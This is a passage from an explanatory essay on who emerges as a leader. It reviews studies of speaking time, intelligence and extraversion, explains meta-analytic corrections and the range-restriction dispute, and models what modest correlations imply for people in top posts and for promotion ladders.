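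This experiment is the best experimental support for the strong form, but it also shows how narrow that form is. Participants noticed which remarks were better and gave credit for them, but not when judging leadership. A plausible reason is that they took talking as a sign of willingness to work for the group and good remarks as a sign of ability, and thought of leadership mainly as willingness. If so, a group might name the talker as its leader and still adopt the quieter member's solution. This is also only one laboratory experiment, and it may have missed a real effect of quality on leadership.

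More recent work suggests that quality also matters. Nikoleizig, Schmukle and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating contributors to performance evaluations in small groups*, had 164 people solve a problem alone and then again in 41 teams. The solo round gave the researchers a measure of each person's competence before anyone had heard them speak. Teammates and qualified outside observers then evaluated each person's performance. Competence raised the evaluations, but speaking time and physical expressiveness raised them more. Likeability also made a difference.

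The result fits the weak form, with two qualifications. First, the raters judged performance, not leadership, although later authors sometimes cite the study as if it were about who is fit to lead. Second, giving more credit to people who talk more is partly fair, because someone who works out the answer but keeps quiet contributes little to the team's performance, however competent they are.

### The 33 groups of MacLaren and colleagues

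MacLaren and colleagues thought both kinds of earlier research had a serious weakness. Experiments restricted how people could communicate, or what reliable information they had, so the groups didn't behave much like real ones. Studies that let groups talk freely often failed to control for members' traits and roles, so these could have produced both the talking and the leadership.

The 33 groups of students could talk freely while planning and playing a simulation game, and they nominated leaders after each stage. The researchers also had the students' scores on the kind of cognitive ability and personality tests that employers use, and they took account of gender.

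If intelligent students both talk more and get more nominations, controlling for these traits removes that source of the correlation by comparing students of equal intelligence. It doesn't rule out reverse causation, in which a group starts to treat someone as its leader and that person talks more as a result. Economists call both problems endogeneity, which means that the supposed cause is affected by the outcome or is correlated with something else that affects the outcome.

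The usual remedy is a two-stage estimate. As an invented example, suppose a researcher assigns seats at random. On average, people in central seats talk for ten minutes and receive 2.5 nominations, and people at the edge talk for six minutes and receive 1.5.

In the first stage, the researcher uses only the seat to predict how long each person will talk, so everyone in a central seat gets a prediction of ten minutes and everyone else six. In the second stage, the researcher compares the nominations with these predictions and ignores how long each person really talked. Four more predicted minutes go with one more nomination:

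effect of one extra minute = (2.5 − 1.5) / (10 − 6) = .25 nominations

A simple comparison of talkers and non-talkers might have given .40 nominations per minute. The extra .15 would then come from people the group already respected, who both talk more and get nominated more. Seating can't reflect that respect, because the researcher assigned seats by lot.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the seat affects nominations only through talking. If people also tend to see whoever sits at the head of the table as the boss, the method wrongly attributes that effect of the seat to talking. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so readers have to judge whether the assumption is believable. MacLaren and colleagues didn't randomly assign how long each student talked, so their causal claim depends on assumptions of this kind.

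In their data, speaking time still had a direct effect on leader emergence after they accounted for intelligence, personality, gender and endogeneity. MacLaren describes speaking time as far more strongly associated with emergence than any of the test scores. Gender had the second strongest association, but it was much weaker. Men received about one more vote than otherwise comparable women who talked as much, and the gap was largest among the people with the most votes in their group.

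These results support the weak form but count against a literal reading of the strong form, since a man and a woman who spoke for the same time didn't get the same number of votes. Whether the quality of the remarks mattered is a separate question, and a test score is a poor measure of that quality, because a bright student can still talk nonsense about a war game she doesn't understand. In PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be* (2021), MacLaren said that researchers may not yet have found the best way to measure the content of speech without observer bias. He added that interruptions, posture and changes in vocal pitch, which go along with talking, might also matter.

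MacLaren also reports that the test scores showed no association with leader emergence, and suggests that speaking time masked any influence they had. This is weak evidence against a link between intelligence and leader emergence. If the groups averaged seven members, about 230 students took part, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of .17 about a quarter of the time.

### Climbing Everest over Zoom

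Five years later, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, in *Signaling with babble?*, repeated the test with a different task. They also asked whether people notice who talks, which they must if talking makes someone look like a leader. According to LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), the researchers put 198 students into 38 teams that met on Zoom and tried to reach the summit of Mount Everest in a simulation. Each member had information the others lacked, such as the weather forecast or the climbers' health, and teams that failed to share it did worse.

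The researchers assigned the roles at random, so a naturally forceful student was no more likely than a shy one to get the important information. They used the recordings to measure the proportion of time each person spoke. Afterwards the students ranked one another by how much each had led and estimated how much each had talked.

Team members judged one another's speaking time well. People who spoke more on average were more likely to emerge as leaders, and so were people whose teammates thought they had spoken more. The measured time is the better evidence, because the same students estimated speaking time and ranked leadership in one survey, and a student who admires a teammate may overestimate both.

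According to LSU's account, speaking more caused others to see the speaker as a leader. Randomly assigning the roles makes this more credible than it would be in an ordinary meeting, but the researchers did not randomise how much each person spoke. A role can also raise someone's standing directly. When a climber falls ill, for example, the team has to follow the advice of whoever has the health information, even if that person gives it in one sentence.

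The researchers also looked at whether it matters how people spread their talking over the session. Variation in someone's speaking time was not related to leadership in the same way as the average amount, but the design couldn't show whether the pattern has any effect. It remains unclear whether a steady speaker gains more than one who says the same amount in two long bursts.

Unlike MacLaren and colleagues, Loignon and colleagues found that gender had little effect on who emerged as leader once they took speaking time into account. The difference could be real, since people may more readily picture a man in charge in a military or business game than on a mountain expedition. It could also be chance. Even if half of the 198 students were women, a study of this size would miss a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time.

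In *Who Gets the Floor?*, Drisdelle (2026) asks whether men lead more because they talk more. In the first of five studies, women spoke less than men, which helped explain why they were less likely to become leaders. Drisdelle wanted conditions in which everyone had an equal chance to speak and little reason to fear for their reputation. Such conditions presumably leave less room for bias against speakers known to be women, so the study can't show how large that bias is elsewhere. Talking less and getting fewer votes for the same amount of talk could both hold women back, and the three studies don't rule that out.

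### Who gets to talk

People rarely compete for speaking time on equal terms. Expectation states theory, a sociological account of status, describes how groups can ascribe leadership to people because of features such as sex and age. Members give more chances to speak to the people they expect more from. In that case, speaking time correlates strongly with leadership because members already respected the people who spoke most.

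Garnett tested this on mock juries of four to six people, who discussed a case about mandatory retirement for up to an hour while observers behind a two-way mirror timed every speaker. The analysis covered sex, age, body size and social class, and it showed that the groups gave people speaking time partly on the basis of these characteristics. Age had the largest effect through speaking time (.21 on a scale like that of a correlation), followed by sex (.09), class (.05) and size (.02).

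But talking in the *first minute* also had an effect of .49 on leadership with those four characteristics held constant. Hardly anything has happened after one minute, so the early speakers can't have been talking because the discussion had made them leaders. They might still have had other advantages that the analysis didn't include, such as a confident manner, a good education or a friend in the group. All the variables together, including age, sex and who spoke first, explained only 35 percent of the differences in leadership ratings in these juries.

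The timing of speech also mattered in *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, where the amount of speech was the best predictor of whom participants chose as leader. When the researchers divided each session into five equal parts, being chosen correlated about .44 with a person's share of the talking in the first part, but only about .30 in the third and fourth. The chosen leaders opened the conversation but did not go on to dominate it. This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the babble hypothesis, in which a minute of talk should count the same whenever it comes.

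One explanation is that people who speak first want to lead. *Social bonding in groups of humans selectively increases inter-status information exchange* describes 176 groups of three that each elected a leader within four minutes. Leaders spoke for longer in total than followers, by about .6 of a standard deviation, and the leader started the interaction in 40 percent of the groups, against the 33 percent expected by chance. Leaders also said that they had been more willing to take the role. If willingness makes people both talk and get elected, paying a reluctant member to talk more would improve that member's chance of election less than the correlation suggests.

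The evidence on whether leading makes people talk more is mixed. *Dominance as expressed and inferred through speaking time* (Schmid Mast, 2002) pooled studies of speaking time and dominance. People assigned a dominant role by researchers talked more, and this link was stronger than the one between a dominant personality and talking, which suggests that a position can make people talk more. But in the virtual teams, leaders appointed by the researchers took no larger share of the talking than anyone else. Garnett's review describes another way that leading can increase talking. As a group grows, its members direct more and more of their remarks to the top person, who then has to answer them.

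Schmid Mast also separated studies of how much dominant people actually talk from studies of whether observers see talkative people as dominant. The association was stronger in the second group. Listeners therefore seem to overestimate how much talking reveals about dominance, though questionnaires measure dominance imperfectly, which alone would weaken the first association. The link between talking and dominance grew steadily with the number of people in the group, and it was stronger for men than for women.

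### Intelligence and talking

If talking more helps people become leaders, intelligence may work partly through speaking time. An intelligent person will often have more to say, and according to LSU's account, speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence. If so, controlling for speaking time removes part of the effect of intelligence, just as controlling for calories would hide the effect of appetite on weight. MacLaren and colleagues' results therefore can't show that intelligence doesn't matter.

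If intelligence affected leadership only by making people talk more, we could roughly estimate the correlation between intelligence and leadership by multiplying two others: intelligence with speaking time, and speaking time with leadership. This is the same method as in the chain through perceived intelligence.

The pooled correlations with leadership are .17 for intelligence and .65 for talking, so intelligence would have to correlate about .26 with talking for talking to account for the whole association between intelligence and leadership. The closest measurement in Prüfer's groups was the correlation between intelligence and the number of answers a student proposed, which was .14, or around .25 after allowing for chance in who came forward. Multiplying these by .65 gives .09 and .16, so talking could account for between half and nearly all of the association.

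The range widens further if part of the .65 comes from leaders talking more because they are leaders. If the true effect were .40, talking would account for between .06 and .10 of the .17. Proposing an answer also differs from talking for ten minutes, so an intelligent student might do more of one and less of the other.

Giving every group member the same speaking time in an experiment could help show why intelligent people are more likely to lead. Their advantage should shrink if they lead mainly because they talk more, and grow if long-winded members normally keep the better ideas from being heard.

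## How corrections and study design change the estimates

Judge, Colbert and Ilies reported three average correlations between intelligence and leadership (.17, .21 and .27), which differ only in their statistical corrections. Researchers using similar corrections once estimated the correlation between intelligence and job performance at .51, and psychologists later lowered that estimate to .31, mainly by rejecting one of the corrections. The leadership estimates therefore depend partly on choices that other analysts might have made differently.

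### From .17 to .27

If people take two versions of an intelligence test, their scores will differ a little, and raters who watch the same discussion will disagree about who led it. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that isn't noise of this kind. For the two kinds of measure in the 2004 collection, the reliabilities averaged .88 and .77. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so the analyst divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

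.17 / √(.88 × .77) = .17 / .82 = .21

The other correction deals with range restriction. Judge and his co-authors compared the spread of intelligence scores in the samples with the spread in the norms that test publishers collect from a broad population. The ratio of the two, called u, averaged .835. On the IQ scale, this means that the standard deviation in a typical sample was about 12.5 points instead of 15. The usual formula, with U standing for 1/u, is:

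r in the population = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

With r = .21 and U = 1.20, the corrected correlation is .25. In the samples, people one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence average .21 standard deviations above the mean in leadership. A standard deviation of intelligence in the population is 1.2 times as large, so it should give about 1.2 times the advantage. The square root in the correction formula accounts for leadership scores also varying slightly more in the population.

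The paper reports .27 because Judge and his co-authors corrected each study separately and then averaged the results, which can give a different answer from correcting the average once. Suppose half the studies had a u of .67 and the other half had no range restriction, so that the average u was still .835. A correlation of .21 would become .31 in the restricted half and stay at .21 in the rest, for an average of .26. Correcting study by study is the better method when each study's details are available, so .27 is the better estimate.

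| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| .17 | How well does a real test score predict a real leadership rating in groups like those studied? |
| .21 | How closely are intelligence and leadership related in such groups, apart from noise in the measures? |
| .27 | How closely would they be related in the whole population, apart from noise? |

An employer has to use the test with all its noise but cares about how well people really lead, so personnel psychologists usually correct only for noise in the outcome measure. That would put the 2004 figure at .19 at most. Comparing raw correlations avoids having to choose a correction. In studies from this century, the raw correlation between intelligence and job performance averages .16, almost the same as the .17 for leadership.

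### The case for correcting

Frank Schmidt, who developed this kind of meta-analysis with John Hunter, defended the method in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011). Every real data set contains sampling error and measurement error, so an analyst who ignores them will misjudge both the size of a relationship and how much it varies.

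In one example, 16 studies examined a clerical test in different organisations. The correlations with job performance ranged from .02 to .39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error accounted for 98 percent of this variation, so there was little reason to think that the test worked in some offices and not in others, as most personnel psychologists believed about such tests until the 1970s. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation was .32, with a standard deviation between settings of only .01.

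That example needed no correction for range restriction, the correction that researchers dispute. They agree that range restriction lowers correlations and that the formula is right when the analyst knows u, but disagree about how large the restriction usually is and what to do when nobody recorded it.

### How .51 became .31

The .51 came from Hunter's analysis of several hundred studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to match people to jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced his calculation in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. It started from an average observed correlation of .28. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raised this to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51.

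To correct for range restriction, Hunter needed the spread of scores among applicants for each job. He didn't have it, so he pooled the scores of people working in all the jobs and used that spread instead, which gave him a u of .67. But none of these workers had been hired because of this test, since about 80 percent of the studies tested people already in the job, and in the others the employers never saw the scores.

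If a firm hires on something else, the spread of test scores narrows only as far as the test overlaps with whatever the firm did use:

u for the test = √(1 − r² × (1 − s²))

Here r is the correlation between the test and the hiring method, and s is the same ratio as u, but for scores on the hiring method. Suppose a firm interviews its applicants and hires the best 30 percent, which reduces the spread of interview scores to .52 of what it was among all applicants. If interview scores correlate .50 with the test, then u for the test is √(1 − .25 × .73) = .90. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations above about .50 between different kinds of hiring method. To get Hunter's .67, nearly every firm would have had to use a hiring method almost identical to the test and turn away most applicants. In a later set of 264 similar studies, u was .94.

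Other meta-analysts had made a related mistake by taking u from the few studies that had tested applicants, where it can be small, and applying it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues corrected for noise in the performance ratings but mostly left out the range restriction correction, and they added newer data. Their average correlation was .31. Correcting for the largest range restriction they thought plausible would raise it only to .34.

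Correcting for noise also involves judgement. The National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the test battery in 1989 assumed that supervisors' ratings had a reliability of .80, which raises an observed correlation of .25 to .28. Assuming .60, as Sackett and colleagues preferred, raises it to .32, and assuming .52, as others do, raises it to .35. The .52 is the reliability of a single supervisor's ratings. If five raters agree with one another at that level, their average has a reliability of about .84, so the high reliabilities in the leadership studies are believable where several group members rated each person.

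In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the correlation with job performance for a combination of six hiring methods, with and without an intelligence test. Dropping the test lowered the correlation from .66 to .46 on the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 on the new ones.

### The replies

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) sets out conditions under which studies of existing staff can have severe range restriction. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen if a firm hired on something very close to the test and took fewer than about one applicant in ten, but they find it implausible that the average study was like that. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they favour correcting whenever the analyst has the necessary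 information. Meta-analysts usually lack it because most studies don't report how the employees got their jobs.

The psychologists Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran inferred that studies of applicants and studies of existing staff have about equal range restriction, because intelligence tests predict performance about equally well in both. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* questions this inference and acknowledges that its authors had used some terms loosely. The inference also doesn't show how much restriction there is, since the correlations would be just as similar if neither kind of study had much.

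Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, trace the controversy to the original test battery and argue that a lower figure leads to several paradoxes. Most of the critics named here continued the dispute together in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) attribute overcorrection to the use of national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent applicants for the job. Over four waves of data, applicants for the same occupation became more alike in intelligence, which they attribute to rising education. They conclude that corrections are now minimal in about 75 percent of cases. They report that old corrected estimates of the share of variance explained are up to sixteen times as large as current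 ones (42.3 versus 2.6 percent), which is a fourfold difference in r (.65 versus .16).

### What the dispute means for leadership

Only part of this criticism applies to the .27 estimate. Judge and his co-authors used national norms, which are appropriate for estimating how intelligence and leadership are related in the general population, but not for estimating how well intelligence predicts leadership among applicants for one job.

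A u of .835 is also believable for that purpose. Sackett and colleagues cite data from 174 American colleges, where the spread of SAT scores among enrolled students was about .83 of the spread among applicants. Many studies of leader emergence use students, and college applicants are more alike than the general population. For employees, they cite evidence that applicants for a given job have a spread about 10 percent narrower than the whole workforce. If hiring then narrows the spread to .93 of that among applicants, the two together give .90 × .93, or about .84. So even figures from critics of the correction roughly support the one that Judge and his co-authors made.

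Judge, Colbert and Ilies also found that the average intelligence of a sample and the spread of its scores affected the correlation in opposite directions. The correction formula uses only the spread, so it assumes that an extra 10 IQ points bring the same advantage whether the group averages 100 or 120. Students at a selective university have higher and less varied scores than the population, and the formula adjusts only for the smaller spread. If the average matters too, the .27 could be somewhat wrong for the whole population, and finding out by how much would require testing more ordinary groups.

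### Published and unpublished studies

Journals tend to prefer striking results, so researchers may leave weak correlations unpublished. Judge and his co-authors included unpublished studies, so we can check for this bias. The average correlation was .31 in published studies and .23 in unpublished ones. If the samples were split fairly evenly between the two groups, a gap of .08 would rarely arise by chance.

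The .27 is about halfway between the published and unpublished averages, so it already allows for some publication bias. But meta-analysts never find all the unpublished studies. If there were three participants in unpublished studies for every one in a published study, and the missing studies resembled the ones that turned up, the average would be .25. As the number of such studies grew, it would approach .23. It could fall below .23 only if the missing results were weaker than the unpublished ones Judge and his co-authors found. That is possible, because a dissertation with a null result is easier to track down than a study nobody wrote up.

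Publication bias may not fully explain the higher figure from published studies. Those studies may have used better tests or longer group tasks, in which case that figure would be closer to the truth.

### One average for different settings

Sampling error and differences between studies in reliability and range restriction explained only 19.3 percent of the variance in the 2004 correlations, compared with 98 percent for the clerical test. This contradicts the 1986 conclusion that methodological differences could account for most of the variation.

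The percentage of variance that artefacts explain depends on sample size, however. Large samples contain little sampling error, so the percentage is small even if the settings differ only modestly. If the samples had been a quarter of the size, artefacts would have explained nearly half the variance with the same real differences. The standard deviation of the true correlations, about .17, is a better measure of how much settings differ. Sackett and colleagues give a standard deviation of .14 for intelligence and job performance.

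They recommend reporting an average together with its spread, so that structured interviews predict job performance at ".42, plus or minus .24". Reported this way, intelligence predicts leadership at .27, plus or minus .22. They suggest that such ranges are wide partly because a single label covers things that researchers should keep separate. This clearly applies to the 2004 average, which mixes tests with ratings of intelligence, and leader emergence with leader effectiveness. However, the average for tests and emergence alone is .25, so separating them barely changes the estimate. Much of the variation must come from differences between groups and tasks that the studies didn't record.

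### Where the scores come from

Having the same people rate both intelligence and leadership inflates the .60 correlation for perceived intelligence but cannot affect correlations with test scores. It also slightly raises the overall average of .27, because that average includes at least the nine samples behind the .60. If those samples were of average size, leaving them out would lower the overall average to about .25.

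The correlation between extraversion and leadership is weaker when people answer personality questionnaires carelessly or describe themselves as they would like to be. Correcting for unreliability doesn't fully fix this, because someone with a flattering view of himself will give the same flattering answers if tested again. But the questionnaires also partly record past leadership, which strengthens the correlation.

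The wording of the questions also matters. In the figures that Sackett and colleagues collected, extraversion correlates .10 with job performance when questionnaires ask how people behave in general, and .21 when they ask how people behave at work. Work-specific questions may measure the relevant trait better, or they may partly measure how well people's jobs are going. Most leadership studies probably used general questionnaires, so extraversion's true correlation with leadership could be higher than .33. The .33 estimate is already about three times the .10 for job performance. Extraversion apparently helps people get chosen as leaders much more than it helps them do their work.

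### Comparing people only within their group

In a leaderless group discussion, members judge one another only against the three or four other people in their group. A student with an IQ of 115 may lead a group of average students but be overlooked in a group of brilliant ones. If researchers pool everyone and correlate raw test scores with leadership ratings, chance differences in group composition weaken the correlation.

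For randomly formed groups of n people, the pooled correlation is the correlation within groups multiplied by √(1 − 1/n). A correlation of .25 within groups would therefore appear as .22 in groups of four and .24 in groups of ten. This lowers the estimates for intelligence and extraversion by the same proportion, so their order does not change. Researchers can avoid the reduction by comparing each person's score with the group's average, as Prüfer did.

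If one member of a small group collects most of the nominations, the others can't, so four people from the same group provide less evidence than four people from separate groups. An analyst who treats them as independent will get confidence intervals that are too narrow, making the results look more certain than they are.

### Correlation and cause

Part of the correlation between intelligence and leadership could come from other differences between people, such as family wealth. Wealthy parents might both raise a child's test scores and give the child an assured manner that groups respond to. If, to use invented numbers, wealth correlated .30 with intelligence and had an effect of .20 on leadership apart from intelligence, it would add .30 × .20 = .06 to the correlation between intelligence and leadership. An observed correlation of .25 would then reflect a real effect of only .19.

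Confounding could also make the correlation understate the effect of intelligence, for example if clever students tended to be shy for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. But intelligence is nearly unrelated to extraversion in the pooled data, so this bias should be small. Advantages of family and schooling mostly come together, so confounding has probably inflated the correlation more than it has reduced it.

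Reverse causation is less of a concern for intelligence than for extraversion. Researchers usually give the intelligence test before the group meets, and earlier leadership experience, such as captaining a school team, is unlikely to improve vocabulary much.

The two-stage method that MacLaren and colleagues used for speaking time would be hard to apply to intelligence, because it is difficult to find anything that changes intelligence without also changing schooling, health or confidence. Researchers could instead compare siblings, who share a family background but have different test scores, and see which ones become leaders in their groups.

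### A defensible range

Extraversion's .33 also needs a correction for range restriction before it can be compared fairly with intelligence's .25. Sackett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of personality tests in which U, calculated from published norms, averaged 1.10. If U is the same in the leadership samples, extraversion's correlation in the whole population would be about .36.

The estimate of publication bias comes from the 2004 data on intelligence, where the lowest average (.23) is about 15 percent below the overall average (.27). This section has no similar comparison for extraversion, so the table assumes the bias is equally large for both traits.

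| Basis for the correlation with leader emergence | Intelligence (tests) | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected for unreliable measures | .19 | .33 |
| The same, reduced by 15 percent for publication bias | .16 | .28 |
| Corrected for unreliable measures and range restriction | .25 | .36 |
| The same, reduced by 15 percent for publication bias | .21 | .31 |

A defensible range for the average correlation is therefore about .16 to .25 for intelligence and .28 to .36 for extraversion. At these correlations, the more intelligent of two people has a 55 to 58 percent chance of scoring higher as a leader, and the more extraverted of two has a 59 to 62 percent chance. Accounting for small groups would raise both correlations slightly, and accounting for confounding would probably lower them, but the ranges include neither adjustment because nobody has measured either effect across the whole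 collection of studies. Within any one row of the table, the correlation for extraversion is .10 to .14 higher than the one for intelligence.

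## What a modest correlation implies for the very top positions

Many of the studies behind these ranges compared people in groups of four to ten, where the top scorer is on average only 1σ to 1.5σ above the mean in leadership. A president or the head of a giant company has come out ahead of millions. Leaderless group discussions can't reproduce selection on that scale, so estimating what a correlation of about .2 means for such posts requires a model, and the estimate depends more on the model the higher the post.

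### How bright the average leader should be

Suppose that everyone in a country has a score for attained power, which ranks them from least to most powerful. Suppose also that power and intelligence both follow the bell curve, and that the straight-line relationship between them holds at every level. Statisticians call two such variables jointly normal. Someone who stands p standard deviations above average in power then has an expected intelligence of r × p. Averaging this over everyone above a cut-off gives:

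average intelligence of leaders (in σ) = r × average power of leaders (in σ)

The average power of the people above a cut-off equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people above it. One person in a million lies above 4.75σ, where the curve's height is .00000495. Dividing that by .000001 gives an average of 4.95σ.

Defensible estimates of the correlation for intelligence range from roughly .17 to .27. At r = .17, the most powerful one-millionth of people would average .84σ above the mean in intelligence, an IQ of about 113. At r = .27, they would average 1.34σ, an IQ of about 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. For them to average 3σ (an IQ of 145), r would have to be about .6.

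| Who counts as a leader | Average power | Average IQ if r = .17 | Average IQ if r = .27 | Average IQ if r = .60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1.75σ | 104 | 107 | 116 |
| Top 1 percent | 2.67σ | 107 | 111 | 124 |
| Top thousandth | 3.37σ | 109 | 114 | 130 |
| Top millionth | 4.95σ | 113 | 120 | 145 |

At r = .27, people in the top millionth for power should average only 13 IQ points more than people in the top tenth. So if the correlation is modest, the most powerful people should be bright but not exceptionally so. They should stand out a little more in extraversion, averaging 1.4σ to 1.8σ above the mean if its correlation with power is between .28 and .36.

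Leaders would still differ in IQ almost as much as other people do. At r = .27, the standard deviation of IQ among the top millionth would be 14.5 points, compared with 15 in the population. About one in twelve of them would have a below-average IQ, and about one in four would have an IQ above 130.

### How much a high IQ improves the odds

In the same model, at r = .27, people who are 3σ above average in intelligence average .81σ above the mean in power, with a standard deviation of .96σ. Their chance of exceeding 2.33σ in power, the cutoff for the top 1 percent, is 5.8 percent. That is about 7 times the .8 percent chance for someone of average intelligence.

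For the top millionth, the same calculation gives about 2 in 100,000 for the person at +3σ and 4 in 10 million for the average person, a ratio of about 53. The head start of .81σ is the same at both cut-offs, but it makes a bigger proportional difference at the higher one because the bell curve falls away faster further out. With r = .17, the ratios would be about 4 for the top 1 percent and 12 for the top millionth.

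It may seem odd that very intelligent people are 53 times as likely to reach the top and yet leaders average an IQ of only 120. The explanation is that very intelligent people are rare. Take a country of 100 million people with 100 top posts, and r = .27:

| IQ | People | Top posts they hold | Posts per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 50 million | 8 | 0.2 |
| 100 to 115 | 34 million | 28 | 0.8 |
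| 115 to 130 | 14 million | 39 | 2.9 |
| 130 to 145 | 2.1 million | 20 | 9.5 |
| Above 145 | 135,000 | 4 | 31 |

(The posts add up to 99 because of rounding.) The rate in the last column rises steeply with intelligence, but the number of people falls even more steeply above 130. People with an IQ above 145 are by far the most likely to hold a post, but they hold only 4 of the 100.

If a researcher tested everyone in this country, the correlation between IQ and holding a top post would be only about .0013. Intelligence would explain about two millionths of the variance, because almost nobody, whatever their IQ, holds such a post. The same happens with other rare outcomes. According to *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, Robert Rosenthal showed in 1990 that aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half while explaining .11 percent of the variance.

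### Why the best on one trait are rarely the best on the other

Under the model, power is a weighted sum of intelligence and everything else that helps or hinders a person, such as personality, family, health, ambition and luck:

power = r × intelligence + √(1 − r²) × everything else

At r = .27, intelligence has a weight of .27 and everything else combined has a weight of .96. The typical member of the top millionth is 1.3σ above average in intelligence and 4.8σ above average in everything else, for a weighted total of 4.95σ. Because the weights are so unequal, people reach the top millionth mostly by being extreme in factors other than intelligence.

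The most intelligent person in a random group of a thousand scores about +3.2σ in intelligence, so she can expect to be about .9σ above average in power. But the most powerful person in the group is at about +3.2σ in power, and among the other 999 there is nearly always someone whose other advantages outweigh her intelligence. The most intelligent person is also the most powerful about 1 percent of the time, which is ten times as often as if intelligence were irrelevant.

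As the group grows, the most intelligent member's chance of holding the top position falls, but her advantage over a random member rises. In the country of 100 million, each of the 100 most intelligent people has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of holding one of the 100 top posts, roughly 200 times the general rate. Even so, only about one in fifty such countries would have a person in both groups. With any correlation short of a perfect one, this overlap shrinks as the population grows, though more slowly when the correlation is high.

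The drop from 4.95σ in power to 1.34σ in intelligence is regression to the mean. People selected for one quality are, on average, less extreme in any other quality that correlates imperfectly with it. The drop doesn't imply that anything makes leaders less intelligent.

### Baseball and the promotion ladder

So far the model treats the whole climb to the top as one contest. Real careers consist of many contests, and a small advantage in each can add up.

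Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variance in whether a major-league batter gets a hit in one attempt comes from differences in batting skill. The median guess of 61 psychologists at Yale was 25 percent. The actual figure is about a third of 1 percent, equivalent to a correlation of about .06, because even a very good batter fails about two times in three and a weak one about four times in five.

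Skill matters much more over a season, because a player's luck tends to cancel out across days while his skill persists. By Abelson's figures, skill would explain about 64 percent of the variance in players' averages over 550 attempts, a correlation of .80. Part of the paradox also arises because each attempt has only two possible outcomes, as the biostatistician James Hanley argued in a 1986 draft response.

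Abelson warned that this kind of growth happens only where effects accumulate. He didn't expect it for variables that don't come in episodes, such as summary measures of personality traits. An intelligence test score is also a summary measure, but promotions are episodes, so its effects could accumulate across them. Whether to expect further growth depends on whether r describes one episode or a whole career. A rating after an hour's group discussion is like one at-bat, but the rank an officer holds at fifty sums up a career, so its correlation already includes any accumulation.

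The difference matters a good deal at the top. Suppose that people compete for six successive promotions, each of which goes to the top tenth of those who won the one before, so that one entrant in a million wins the last. Intelligence correlates .27 with success in the first promotion. In one version, everything else about a person also stays the same throughout, so the six promotions amount to a single selection. In the other, intelligence stays the same but everything else is luck, drawn afresh each time.

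| Promotions won | Share of entrants left | Average IQ if everything else carries over | Average IQ if luck starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 111 | 114 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 114 | 120 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 116 | 126 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 118 | 132 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 120 | 137 |

If luck is drawn anew at each promotion, the people at the top average 2.5σ above the mean in intelligence instead of 1.3σ. (With r = .17, they would average 1.7σ, an IQ of about 125.) The chance that someone at +3σ reaches the top rises from 2 to about 9 in 100,000. Average IQ rises by 7 points at the first promotion but only 5 at the last, because the remaining candidates are more alike in intelligence.

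Real careers lie somewhere between the two columns, because some influences on them last, such as ambition, extraversion and family connections, while others are temporary, such as a boss retiring or a lucky product launch. Kenny and Zaccaro's estimates, which rest on only 25 people, put the correlation between intelligence and a person's lasting tendency to lead at .28 to .36. If top posts went strictly to the people with the strongest tendency to lead, the most powerful one in a million would have an average IQ of 121 to 127.

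### Simulated companies

The best-known demonstration of such accumulation concerns sex rather than intelligence. In 1996 Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich simulated a company with eight levels in which men received slightly better evaluations than women. According to *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a bias that explained only 1 percent of the variance in evaluations could produce large differences between the shares of men and women who reached the higher levels. That bias corresponds to a correlation of .10. Later simulations also used a bias of 5 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of .22, about the same as the correlation between intelligence and leadership.

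Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, built on this design. In their simulation, employees' projects succeeded or failed by a coin toss, and the employees rated most promotable moved up at intervals. When sex had no effect, men and women each held half the posts at every level. When several biases were added at once, such as less credit for women's successes and more blame for their failures, sex explained about 2 percent of the variance in credit for a project (a correlation of .15), and men came to dominate the upper levels.

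The most frequent biases did the most damage. Giving women fewer special assignments, each worth three ordinary projects, had less effect across the company because such assignments were rare. The effects of intelligence could plausibly add up as those of the frequent biases did, since it can help a little in nearly every meeting and memo.

The number of levels in a company also matters. In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) compared simulated companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers, on five, six and seven levels. Smaller companies tended to have more women near the top, partly because managers went through fewer promotion contests to get there. If intelligence works the same way, the head of a five-level firm should be less exceptional in intelligence than the head of a seven-level firm, even if intelligence counts equally in each promotion.

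These results come from simulations and depend on conditions that real firms may not meet. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the men's advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. It also required a constant difference between men's and women's average ratings and a low, constant rate of random departures. When departures depended on performance, the advantage was smaller.

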